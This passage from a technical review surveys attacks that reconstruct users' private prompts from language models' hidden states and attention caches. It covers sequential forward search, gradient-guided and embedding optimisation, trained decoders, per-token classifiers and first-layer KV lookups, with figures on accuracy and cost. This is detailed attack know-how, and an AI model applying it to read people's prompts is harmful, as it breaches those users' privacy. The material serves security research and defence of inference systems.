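which is true from 3,863 tokens onwards. At that length, at least two prompts must share a last-token state, however the model was trained. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers would only raise the limit to 7,725 tokens.

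This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns exact real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, so even one could encode any possible prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues stress in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that actual transformers operate on a finite number of bits. The weights that a computer can store also form a finite set, which has measure zero, so a guarantee that ignores sets of measure zero doesn't strictly apply to any model on a computer.

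Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can create collisions, but they also describe hidden states as lossless encodings of the user's exact input. A single 16-bit state can't losslessly encode every possible input once prompts are long enough.

The limit of 3,863 tokens assumes that the model uses every possible combination of bits, which no real model is likely to do. If the states were spread at random over all combinations, the first collisions would probably appear at about half that length, because the number of pairs of prompts grows much faster than the number of prompts. Real states aren't random, so collisions could start earlier or later.

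But nearly all of the prompts in this count are meaningless strings of tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it contains far less than 17 bits of information per token. If it contained 4 bits per token, for example, the count wouldn't guarantee that any two ordinary documents share a hidden state until they were more than 16,384 tokens long.

The limit also applies only to the last-token state. An attacker with the states at every position gets another 65,536 bits for each token, nearly 4,000 times the number needed to identify the token.

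## How is a prompt recovered exactly, one token at a time?

An attacker who has the states at every position can use the forward search mentioned earlier. The state at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*, so the attacker can find the tokens in order, each time keeping the candidate that reproduces the observed state.

### A three-token example

Suppose a vocabulary consists of the tokens A, B and C, with embeddings 1, 2 and 4. The model's only layer adds to each embedding the average of all embeddings up to that position. For the prompt "B A C", the states are 4, 2.5 and 6.33. The attacker sees these three numbers and computes what each candidate would give:

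| Position | Observed state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | **4** | 8 |
| 2, after B | 2.5 | **2.5** | 4 | 7 |
| 3, after B A | 6.33 | 2.33 | 3.67 | **6.33** |

This takes at most nine trials, even though there are 27 possible prompts. A mistake also shows up quickly. If the attacker had chosen A at the first position, the candidates for the second would give 2, 3.5 and 6.5, none of which matches 2.5.

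Recovering a prompt of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* takes at most *V* × *N* trials, compared with *V*^*N* for a blind search. For 50 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256, that is 6.4 million trials instead of about 10²⁵⁵.

The lower figure assumes that only one token fits at each position. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that with *M* matching tokens per position, the search grows to about *M*^*N*. With two matches per position, 50 tokens would have about 10¹⁵ combinations. This estimate is probably too high, because a wrong choice usually leads to a mismatch at the next position, as in the example.

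### Why the numbers don't match exactly

Thomas and colleagues used this search on real models as a first step towards attacking shuffled hidden states. In *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of the work, they call the method conceptually simple but say they know of no earlier description or demonstration of it.

The main practical difficulty is that two computers can get slightly different hidden states from the same prompt and weights. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

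The order can change even on one machine. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and that GPU programs split up their sums differently depending on the number of requests. The resulting differences pass from layer to layer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that generations of Nvidia GPUs also round differently inside their matrix units, in ways Nvidia doesn't document. An attacker usually doesn't know which hardware computed the states or what else it was processing.

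Thomas and colleagues accept a candidate token if the absolute differences between its hidden state and the observed one sum to less than a threshold. If no candidate passes, they take the closest. They used 50 prompts to choose a threshold for each layer. An attacker could do the same in advance with their own prompts.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best threshold rose from 0.6 at layer 1 to 156 at layer 26, or from about 0.00015 to 0.04 per entry across 4,096 entries. Thomas and colleagues suggest that rounding noise spreads as it moves through the layers. But hidden states also grow in magnitude with depth, so the thresholds would rise even if the relative error stayed the same.

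### Trying likely tokens first

Trying candidates in arbitrary order takes *V*/2 trials per position on average, or 128,000 for Gemma-2-2B. Thomas and colleagues instead used the attacked model itself to predict the next token from the part of the prompt they had already recovered, and tried the most likely tokens first. This reduced the average to about 100 trials per position.

Storing the keys and values of the recovered tokens and reusing them for every candidate also made the attack about 20 times faster on ten test prompts. Together, these changes cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

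The main test used 1,000 passages of up to 50 tokens from web pages collected after the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Thomas and colleagues attacked six layers of Gemma-2-2B and six of Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 1 to layer 26. They recovered every passage perfectly from all six Gemma layers and from Llama's layers 1, 6, 11 and 16. They recovered 99.9% of passages from Llama's layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26, for a total of four failures in 12,000 reconstructions. A smaller test on prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

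The failures mostly involved line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, as in "the price price was high". The language model assigns these tokens a low probability, so the attack tries many others first. It may accept one whose error is below the threshold and stop before reaching the correct token, which usually has a smaller error. Deliberate repetitions, as in "he had had an operation", caused no failures. Searching the whole vocabulary and taking the closest match would avoid these errors but take much longer.

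The published algorithm stops and chooses a token before scoring the entire vocabulary, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that this method must score all of it first. Stopping early causes the rare errors.

Likelihood can also help when the attacker sees less than the full hidden state. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack on servers that save work by skipping inactive neurons. The attacker observes a trace of the first layer's activations, which more than one token can match. Trying tokens in order of likelihood then affects which token is recovered as well as how quickly, because the attacker chooses the most plausible match. The attack should therefore work better on ordinary prose than on passwords.

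### Letting the gradient choose the candidates

SipIt, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, uses the same position-by-position search but chooses candidates without predicting the text. It puts a trial vector in place of the unknown token's embedding, computes how changing this vector would change the resulting state, and moves the vector in the direction that brings the state closer to the observed one. It then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. If that token's state matches the observed one, SipIt accepts the token and goes on to the next position. Otherwise it adjusts the vector again. Since it never tries a token twice, it needs at most *V* tests per position.

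Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt recovers the whole prompt with probability one under the assumptions of their injectivity theorem. The proof allows for noise, as long as the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' states. At the second position of the three-token example, the candidates give 2.5, 4 and 7. The smallest gap is 1.5, so with any error below 0.75 the correct token is still the closest match. An error of 0.7 could turn A's 2.5 into 3.2, which is still closest to A, but an error of 0.8 could turn it into 3.3, which is closer to B.

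The tolerance for accepting a match must be at least as large as the error but smaller than half the gap. Measuring the gap requires running every token in the vocabulary through the model, which SipIt is designed to avoid. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest either starting with a small tolerance and increasing it only if no token matches, or setting it in advance from sample states.

They tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90% of them meaningful sentences and 10% random tokens:

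| Method | Mean time per prompt | Tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 28 seconds | 100% |
| Candidates in random order | 3,890 seconds | 100% |
| HardPrompts | 6,133 seconds | 0% |

HardPrompts is a weak baseline here because its designers made it for models that combine images and text, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to replace its objective. The random search may also be slower than necessary. With about 25,000 trials per position, 3,890 seconds comes to about 8 milliseconds per trial, which suggests the search tested candidates one at a time. A GPU can test many at once, as Thomas and colleagues did.

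SipIt also recovered all 150 of the longer prompts, which had 100 tokens each and came from GPT-2's training data, Wikipedia and random tokens. Its running time rose only slightly with layer depth. Random tokens took the least time, averaging 107 seconds, compared with 129 for Wikipedia and 146 for the training data, although times varied widely within each group. Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that the states of natural sentences lie closer together, which gives the search a weaker signal.

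On models with weights rounded to 4 bits (FP4), SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens. At each position, it tried about 60 tokens on Mistral-7B (0.19% of the vocabulary) and about 270 on Llama-3.1-8B (0.21%). Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise, but the search seems to have run on the same rounded model that produced the states. If so, the result shows that rounded models can be inverted, but not how well SipIt works when the attacker's model differs from the victim's.

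Rounding the states themselves would be a harder test. Von Strauss found some collisions with 4-bit activations. When candidates produce the same rounded state, no search can tell them apart using only that state.

Nobody has compared SipIt directly with Thomas and colleagues' attack. SipIt took 549 seconds to recover ten tokens on the rounded Llama model, while their attack typically took two minutes for 50. The hardware and software differed, but on ordinary prose, trying about 100 likely tokens probably takes less computation than trying 270 and computing gradients as well. For random strings, likelihood is little help in choosing which tokens to try, so the gradient should work better.

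### Choosing a token only at the end

Słowikowski and Majewski also use a trial vector, but they finish adjusting it before testing any tokens. At each position, they adjust the vector for up to a fixed number of steps, then test the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to it. They accept the first token that reproduces the observed state. If none does, they choose the nearest one, which may be wrong.

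They attacked the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using the first ten tokens of pages from the C4 web collection:

| Setting | Maximum steps | Maximum tokens tested | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski say the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% came from testing more tokens, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate experiment with the limit still at 2,000 tokens, 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so the extra steps may account for about half of the improvement. The remaining gain is unsurprising, since 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. Testing the whole vocabulary would always find the correct token, provided the method had made no earlier mistake.

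SipIt recovered all of the same 100 prompts, taking 0.65 seconds per token. The method's high-accuracy setting recovered 96% of them and took 30.6 seconds per token, so as an attack it is slower and less accurate than SipIt. Słowikowski and Majewski value the method because it lets them see where the search goes wrong.

Most of the wrong tokens were common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of 542 errors in the baseline run, 417 involved tokens that begin with a space, as most whole words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that common function words have embeddings close to many others, so a small error in the trial vector puts the wrong token first. They found few errors in names, technical terms and digits, and suggest that a random password may be easier to recover than an ordinary sentence.

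The explanation is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Common words make up much of any English text, so they would lead the list of errors even if every token were equally likely to fail. There were also about 3.6 errors per failed prompt, many of which probably followed from an earlier mistake, since a mistake changes the states of all later candidates. SipIt's faster times on random tokens are consistent with the password suggestion. With Thomas and colleagues' ordering, random tokens would take longer, because unexpected tokens come late in the list of candidates.

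### Knowing whether the recovery worked

After choosing each token, Słowikowski and Majewski run it through the model and measure the squared difference between the resulting hidden state and the observed one. For prompts they had recovered exactly, the running total of this error stayed near 10⁻¹¹. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising. By the tenth token, the totals for the two groups differed by about ten orders of magnitude. An attacker can therefore tell whether and where a recovery failed without knowing the original text.

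SipIt accepts a token only if its state matches the observed one, so it performs the same check at every position, although Słowikowski and Majewski say that it gives up this signal by testing tokens during the search. Anyone with the weights and the states can also check a finished reconstruction from any method by running it through the model. When the error jumps, the attacker can go back to that position and test the remaining tokens.

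In the earlier image experiments, a close match didn't prove that the attacker had found the original picture. A match at every position of a prompt is much stronger evidence, because different prompts rarely have nearly identical states. But the ten-orders-of-magnitude gap probably depends on running the attack with the same software and similar hardware, because rounding differences between machines would raise the error of correct tokens well above 10⁻¹¹.

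### What the attacker needs

All three methods need the model's weights, at least up to the attacked layer, because the attacker must compute the states of candidate tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski tested only GPT-2 Small, but Thomas and colleagues showed that the approach also works on models with billions of weights.

The attacker must also know which layer the states come from. This is probably the easiest requirement to get around, because one run of the model produces the states of every layer. The attacker could compare the first observed state with all of them to find the layer that matches.

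Missing positions are a bigger problem. If the state at position 3 is missing, the attacker has to find the third and fourth tokens together from the state at position 4. For GPT-2, this means testing up to 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, pairs. Each further missing state in a row multiplies that number by 50,257, although trying likely tokens first would help with ordinary text.

The search also requires causal attention. In an encoder such as BERT, every position attends to the whole text, so even the first state depends on every token. The attacker then has no position where only one token is unknown.

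### Recovery from the last-token state alone

An attacker who has only the last token's state is missing the states at all earlier positions. In the three-token example, the last state, 6.33, fits both "B A C" and "A B C", because the average ignores the order of the first two tokens. In a real transformer the two prompts would almost certainly have different last states, but the attacker would still have to search over whole prompts instead of single tokens, and SipIt doesn't make that search faster.

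Trained decoders can recover part of the text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to turn one last-token state into several vectors, which a second language model expands into text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. Its output preserved the topic better than the wording. With Llama-3.1-8B, the word-overlap score, which is similar to token F1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones.

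Details are unreliable even when the reconstructed sentence looks right. Zhao and colleagues' decoder turned a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into a list of 14 submitted to the 80th. An attacker with the weights could run this reconstruction through the model and see that the resulting hidden state doesn't match the original, but the mismatch wouldn't directly show which words were wrong.

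## What can optimisation or a trained decoder recover?

The position-by-position search recovers prompts almost perfectly, but it needs the model's weights and has to work from left to right. Other attacks adjust the guesses for all positions at once, or train a decoder on examples to turn hidden states into text. A trained decoder can work without the weights.

### Why optimising the choice of tokens fails

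Gradient descent needs continuous quantities to adjust, whereas tokens are discrete. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan got around this on smaller language models by giving every token in the vocabulary a score at each position. Softmax turns the scores $z_k$ into shares $s_k$ that add up to one, and the trial vector is a blend of all the token embeddings $E_k$:

$$v = \sum_k s_k E_k$$

The attacker adjusts the scores until the blended vectors produce the observed hidden states, then picks the highest-scoring token at each position.

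This barely works on larger models. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it to recover 0.4% of tokens after four layers of Llama-7B and none after eight. Dong and colleagues recovered no tokens even after the second layer of a Llama 2 model.

Qu and colleagues blame the softmax. The effect of a small change in one score on the blend is

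$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_k} = s_k\,(E_k - v)$$

If all 32,000 tokens in Llama-7B's vocabulary start with equal shares, each $s_k$ is 1/32,000, so changing one score hardly moves the blend. If one token has almost the entire share, $v$ is nearly equal to its embedding, so $E_k - v$ is close to zero for that token. The other tokens' shares are also close to zero, so the search can't easily move away from a wrong token.

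Dong and colleagues instead say that the search gets stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the match worse. Their optimiser, AdamW, enlarges its steps when gradients are small, so small gradients may not be the whole explanation.

### Optimising the embeddings instead

Dong and colleagues' first solution, Embedding Recovery, drops the scores and adjusts the vectors themselves. It starts with a vector of zeros at every position and minimises

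$$\|\psi(\hat{w}) - h\|^2$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the whole set of trial vectors, ψ stands for the model's layers up to the attacked one, and $h$ is the observed states. After up to 50,000 steps, it replaces each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

This last step corrects small errors. In the three-token example from the previous section, A, B and C had embeddings 1, 2 and 4. If the search for "B A C" stops at 2.1, 0.9 and 4.2, the nearest tokens are still B, A and C. If the second value were 1.6, the attack would choose B instead of A.

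Embedding Recovery works well in shallow layers, but its gradients explode in deeper ones, reaching a magnitude of about 10¹² by layer 8 of Llama 2. In attacks on 200 prompts at layer 16, its token F1 was only 7.6.

The starting point may be partly responsible. Normalisation is most sensitive when its input is close to zero. Llama models also have no bias terms, so vectors of zeros stay zero through every layer, and each normalisation can enlarge the gradient again. Dong and colleagues didn't test other starting points for this attack.

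Their second solution, Token Basis Selection, builds each trial vector from a fixed set of basis vectors. The singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix, $E = U\Delta V^\top$, provides a basis of 4,096 perpendicular vectors for Llama-3-8B. The attack adjusts the coefficients $z$ in

$$\hat{w} = \frac{5}{\pi}\arctan(zB)$$

where $B$ contains the basis vectors. The arctangent keeps every entry of the trial vector between −2.5 and 2.5. There are 4,096 coefficients per token, compared with about 128,000 scores in the older method. At layer 16 of Llama 2, this attack reached an F1 of 69.

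The method and Embedding Recovery both adjust 4,096 numbers per token, so the number of variables can't explain why the method does better. Changing the basis only rotates the coordinates. Plain gradient descent would follow the same path in either basis, but AdamW scales the step separately for each coordinate, so the rotation can change its path. Dong and colleagues attribute the method's stability to the basis and to the arctangent, which damps the gradient when entries become large.

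The attack usually used the transpose of $V$ as its basis, whose vectors are also perpendicular but have no special relation to the embeddings. It works with this basis, but in one comparison, using the singular vectors themselves raised the best F1 from 90.6 to 95.0 on messages to counsellors and from 76.2 to 80.7 on programming tasks.

### Prompts of thousands of tokens

Dong and colleagues tested Token Basis Selection on the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections, using the hidden states after layer 16 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, F1 was 97.9 on counselling messages, 96.7 on medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on two sets of programming tasks. For the longest prompt, a medical question of 4,112 tokens, F1 was 86.9 and embedding similarity was 95.2.

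This model did not recover any long prompt exactly. An F1 of 86.9 means roughly 540 of the 4,112 tokens were wrong. Even models with much better scores rarely recover a long text exactly. If each token had an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance of getting a whole 384-token message right would be about one in 2,300.

Many of the wrong tokens have embeddings similar to those of the right ones. In a 384-token message about a family dispute, the attack returned "boyfriend" where the original had "friend", the third-nearest token to the trial vector. Other errors were stray fragments, such as "Sony" in the middle of a sentence. A reader could follow the dispute from the reconstruction, but relying on a particular word could mislead an attacker about who was involved.

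Some long prompts are easier to recover exactly. Using activations from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same attack exactly recovered 64% of the 50 longest prompts in one programming collection, with an F1 of 99.8.

Choosing the nearest token without checking it is a weakness that can be avoided. Qu and colleagues also optimise the vectors for all positions, with a penalty that pulls each vector towards its nearest token embedding. They then go through the positions in order, collecting several candidates for each: the tokens nearest to the optimised vector and those that a separate language model predicts from the text recovered so far. They run these candidates through the model and keep the one whose hidden state best matches the observed one. They also describe testing the whole vocabulary, but reject it as too slow.

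In a test on airline reviews, with Llama-65B split evenly between four machines, the method recovered 88.4% of tokens from the states that reach the last machine, after three quarters of the layers. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%. In one review, the new method reproduced nearly everything after the first two sentences, but it changed flight "JP650" on "28th August" to "pp250" on "8th August".

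### A simpler attack from 2026

ActInv, the attack Fan and colleagues introduced in 2026, leaves out most of these additions. It starts from the embeddings of random tokens, takes 2,000 steps to make their hidden states point in the same direction as the observed ones, and then picks the nearest tokens. On ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models, it recovered 92% to 100% of tokens from general questions and medical dialogues.

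This seems to contradict Qu and colleagues, who found that optimising the vectors without a penalty produced meaningless text. But Fan and colleagues attacked the states after only five layers, while Qu and colleagues attacked much deeper states in a larger model. They also used different starting points and distance measures.

Fan and colleagues compared several attacks on Qwen3-8B, again after five layers, using one consumer graphics card. Accuracy here is the average of token precision and recall.

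| Attack | Prompts | Accuracy | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' classifier | Full length | 43.1% | 0.22 min |
| Token Basis Selection | Full length | 88.3% | 7.43 min |
| Qu and colleagues | Full length | 98.5% | 9.59 min |
| ActInv | Full length | 99.5% | 7.20 min |
| SipIt | Shortened | 99.7% | 4.92 min |
| ActInv | Shortened | 99.7% | 0.78 min |

The classifier's time excludes training. SipIt, the gradient-guided search from the previous section, was slow, so Fan and colleagues cut its prompts to a tenth of their length, from an average of 36 tokens to about four.

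Optimising all positions together isn't clearly faster than the best sequential search. Fan and colleagues argue that it is inherently faster, because a sequential search must process a longer text at each position. But an attacker can avoid reprocessing that text by storing the keys and values of the tokens already recovered, as Thomas and colleagues did. Their search took about two minutes for 50 tokens, on different hardware, and Fan and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

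ActInv is also slower than some of Fan and colleagues' figures suggest. They estimate 40 seconds for a 100-token prompt, but they also report 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps, which comes to about 400 seconds.

### Attacking through a public base model

An attacker who doesn't have a modified model's weights can, as mentioned earlier, try those of its public original.

Dong and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the hidden states of each candidate base model to identify which one an adapted model came from. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. It is more accurate on states similar to those it was trained on, so the autoencoder with the smallest error on the adapted model's states indicates the base model. The method almost perfectly distinguished models derived from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. The Llama-3 tests used 201 fine-tuned,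 merged or otherwise adapted versions.

Recovering prompts was much harder with only the base model's weights. The targets were a medical version of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which Dong and colleagues treat as a descendant of Llama-3. With Llama-3's weights unchanged, Token Basis Selection reached an F1 of 32 on counselling messages to the medical model and 28 on those to Llama-3.1. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on about 9,500 general examples to make its states resemble the target's raised F1 to 43 and 31, still far below the 91 achieved by the same settings with weights that matched the target.

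An optimisation attack adjusts candidate input vectors until the hidden states they produce match the observed ones. If the weights used in the attack are slightly wrong, the best match may come from slightly wrong vectors, and choosing the nearest token to each vector then produces wrong words.

Qu and colleagues did better in a related case, recovering about 85% of tokens in an attack on Guanaco-65B. Its developers made Guanaco from Llama-65B with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. The attacker knew Llama's weights but not the corrections on the other machines, so it alternated between improving its guesses of the tokens and estimating the missing corrections. The models, prompts and measures differ too much from Dong and colleagues' to tell how much of the improvement comes from estimating the corrections.

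### Translating hidden states into text

An attacker who can collect hidden states for known texts can treat inversion as translation. Dong and colleagues added a layer to T5, a language model often used for translation, that converts the states into vectors T5 can read. They then trained the combined network to output the original text. By Bayes' rule, the most likely text $x$ for the states $h$ is the one that maximises

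$$p(h \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The first factor measures how well the text explains the states. The second is the text's prior probability, which the decoder learns from its training examples. As with the image decoders, this prior helps when the new input resembles the training data and misleads otherwise.

Dong and colleagues trained one decoder on Instruction-2M, a collection of short instructions, and tested it on states from Llama-3.1-8B:

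| Test prompts | Average tokens | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M | 26 | 96.9 | 61.4% |
| NoRobots | 89 | 65.8 | 13.0% |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 72.9 | 0% |

The NoRobots prompts are half as long as the SyntheticGPT ones but have a lower F1, so the decline depends on the kind of text as well as its length.

A decoder for longer prompts showed the same dependence. After training on the general requests in NoRobots, it reached an F1 of 89 on counselling messages but couldn't meaningfully reconstruct programming tasks. For one database request, much of its output was markers for unknown tokens.

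Decoders and optimisation also make different kinds of mistakes. Optimisation inserts obviously wrong tokens, sometimes in other languages. A decoder writes fluent text but may leave out whole sentences, especially in the middle or at the end, and an attacker may not notice that they are missing.

But small changes to the model's weights affect a trained decoder less. Dong and colleagues trained one on states from Llama-3.1 and used it on states from Llama-3. It reached an F1 of about 79 on counselling messages. Optimisation between the same two models, in the opposite direction, had reached only 31. An attacker who can't query a modified model might do better by training a decoder on a related public model than by using optimisation.

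A decoder can also work from the last-token state alone, with the losses described earlier. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs on 640,000 Wikipedia passages in seven hours on two data-centre graphics cards. When they paired the states with unrelated passages during training, the results collapsed, so the decoder must get information about the text from the state, even though it invents some details. Using a much larger language model to write the text didn't help.

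On clinical summaries, which were absent from the training data, token F1 fell from 42 to 26. The score for Vec2Text, an older decoder that drafts a text and then repeatedly corrects it, fell from 31 to 13. Alhalawani and colleagues used about 2.6 million pairs of prompts and last-token states to train the decoder for their physical attack. They included instructions, questions, conversations and specialist texts to cover more kinds of language.

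### Classifying one state at a time

As the earlier "dog" and "cat" sentences showed, a state depends mainly on its own token. Luo and colleagues collected states from many texts and found that states for the same token, such as "the" or "which", clustered together. An attacker can therefore train a classifier to identify a token from its state alone.

Their classifier is a six-layer feed-forward network with one output for every token in the vocabulary. The attacker sends their own text through the system, records the states, and trains the classifier on pairs of states and tokens. About 200 examples per token were enough. Because the classifier handles each position separately, an early mistake doesn't cause later ones, and a longer prompt isn't harder to recover. It also works on BERT, where the sequential search fails.

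Some states are ambiguous without their context. In the three-token model, the second state is 3.5 for both "C A" and "A B". A classifier given only 3.5 can't determine whether the second token is A or B, but a sequential search can because it has already recovered the first token.

When the training and target texts came from the same source, the classifier recovered over 90% of tokens at every layer that Luo and colleagues tested in GPT-2, BERT, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens from Wikipedia but only 61% from a separate collection of questions. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to tokens that never appeared in the training text, which were about a quarter of the tokens in the questions. But even if those tokens made up a quarter of all the words, 98% accuracy on the rest would give about 73% overall, so the unfamiliar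 contexts must also have lowered accuracy.

They placed each token missing from the training set at the end of 256 random sequences and added the resulting states to the set. This usually brought accuracy back above 90%, but at the last layers it was between 81% and 86% on prompts containing personal details.

Those prompts show why token accuracy matters. One was a question about the day of the week on 7 November 1960. The classifier recovered the date from the last layer of Llama-3.2, though it got some surrounding words wrong. Vec2Text produced a fluent question with the wrong date, 1 January 2020.

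Luo and colleagues also tested an attack that uses no sample text and as few as one query token per vocabulary entry. The attacker runs the vocabulary through the model in random order and compares each target state with the resulting states. States that clearly match one token become extra training examples for a classifier. A public language model then fills the remaining gaps, choosing from the five nearest tokens at each position.

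Luo and colleagues describe the accuracy as typically above 50%. Of the 72 results they report for Phi-3.5 and Llama-3.2, 44 are above that level, but none of those come from the last layer. In a GPT-2 example with about 53% accuracy, a question about the word "Slavs" in Yugoslavia's national anthem was still readable, but "Slavs" had become "Slaves".

### What the attacks require

The prices below are Luo and colleagues' estimates for Phi-3.5, based on what Google charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. They cover the training queries, not the attacker's own computing.

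| Attack | What the attacker needs | What comes back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimisation | Weights and all states | Nearly all tokens, with some similar or stray words | Minutes per short prompt |
| Optimisation through a base model | A public relative and sample states | Often only fragments | Fine-tuning, then minutes or more per prompt |
| Text decoder | Similar texts with their states | Fluent text with possible omissions | Training once |
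| Classifier, similar text | 2.4 million query tokens | Over 90% of tokens | $3 |
| Classifier, different text | 73 million query tokens | Usually over 90% of tokens | $91 |
| Few queries, no sample text | 32,000 to 513,000 query tokens | Most tokens in early layers, a minority in the last | $0.04 to $0.64 |

The best method depends partly on how many prompts the attacker wants to read. Optimisation starts again for every prompt, and Dong and colleagues' attack needs about seven times as much time and ten times as much memory on a 70-billion-parameter Llama as on a small one. A trained classifier or decoder can process new prompts quickly, so it suits an attacker who intercepts traffic continuously.

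An attacker who can submit prompts can also check a reconstruction without knowing the weights, by running the reconstructed text through the same system and comparing the resulting hidden states with the recorded ones.

The same check would let an attacker search for the prompt one token at a time by querying the model. If a public language model could rank candidates as well as the attacked model did in Thomas and colleagues' tests, about 100 trials per position would be enough. A 50-token prompt would then take about 127,500 query tokens, because each trial resends the text recovered so far along with the new candidate. This is a small fraction of what the classifiers need for training, but the attacker would have to repeat the search for every prompt.

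## Can a prompt be read from an attention cache or a recurrent state?

Most systems discard a hidden state once the next layer has used it, but they keep the attention cache for as long as a conversation lasts, and sometimes longer. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, point out that even services that run a model inside hardware-protected memory often store the cache outside it. The cache can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and encrypting it would slow the service down, so the cloud provider can read it without breaking in. (This Luo is not the author of the classifier attack in the previous section.)

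### What the cache contains

Let *x* be the vector that enters an attention layer at position *t*, after normalisation. The layer computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q = R_t W_Q\,x,\qquad k = R_t W_K\,x,\qquad v = W_V\,x$$

The three matrices *W* are trained weights, and $R_t$ is the rotation that encodes the position. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the cache omits queries because later tokens need only the keys and values of earlier tokens.

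In Llama-3-8B, *x* has 4,096 entries. The layer has 32 query heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step with 128 entries each, but only eight key heads and eight value heads. Each group of four query heads shares one key head and one value head, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. The stored value therefore has 8 × 128 = 1,024 entries, and $W_V$ is a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix.

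A value gives an attacker 1,024 equations for 4,096 unknowns. The null space of $W_V$ has at least 3,072 dimensions, so the matrix has no inverse. Because the attacker knows the position, they can undo the key's rotation and get another 1,024 equations, but at least 2,048 directions remain undetermined. The query would supply all 4,096 equations, but the cache doesn't contain it.

Other designs store different things:

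| Design | Stored for each token in a layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | A key and a value for every query head | LLaMA-7B, 8,192 numbers |
| Grouped-query attention | A key and a value for every group of heads | Llama-3-8B, 2,048 numbers |
| Multi-head latent attention | One compressed vector, the latent, with a small rotated key | Kimi-VL, 576 numbers |
| Recurrent layer | Nothing, but one fixed-size state for the whole prompt | Kimi-Linear, 524,288 numbers in total |

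With multi-head latent attention, the model can compute keys and values from the latent when it needs them. *Multi-head Temporal Latent Attention* (2025) describes how the model can skip this step by merging the matrices that compute them into the query and output projections.

Plain keys and values are becoming less common. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, surveyed the seven most downloaded families of open models and found that within a year, all except Meta's had moved away from plain keys and values in their newest model. Kimi-K3, released in July 2026, has 69 recurrent layers and 24 latent-attention layers.

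### Looking up tokens in the first layer

An attacker doesn't need to recover *x* to get the prompt. A matrix without an inverse can still map each input in a finite set to a different output, as in the earlier example with a two-token vocabulary.

In the first layer of a Llama model, *x* is the normalised embedding of one token, because attention hasn't yet moved anything between positions. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, use this fact to break KV-Cloak, a defence for caches. They write the value of token *t* as

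$$v(t) = W_V\,N(E[t]) + \beta_V$$

where *E*[*t*] is the token's embedding, *N* is the normalisation and $\beta_V$ is a bias, which Llama models don't have. Everything on the right is public if the weights are. The attacker computes *v*(*t*) once for each of Llama-3's 128,256 tokens, which takes about 263 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and then looks up each stored value in the table.

The position doesn't affect the value, because the rotation applies only to queries and keys. In GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding, the attacker needs a separate table for each position.

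This lookup is simpler than the token-by-token search on hidden states. It treats each position separately, so missing entries don't matter and a mistake at one position can't cause another. It works only in the first layer, because in later layers the value at a position also depends on the tokens before it.

### Three attacks on stored keys and values

Luo, Shao and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. Their inversion attack applies a matrix inverse, or least squares where no inverse exists, and then looks for the matching token embedding.

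The collision attack is the forward search from earlier sections, with cached keys and values in place of hidden states. The attacker runs likely next tokens through a local copy of the model in batches of 256 and measures how far each token's cache entry is from the stolen entry. The attack accepts a token whose distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. It needs the cache from only one layer, which can be at any depth.

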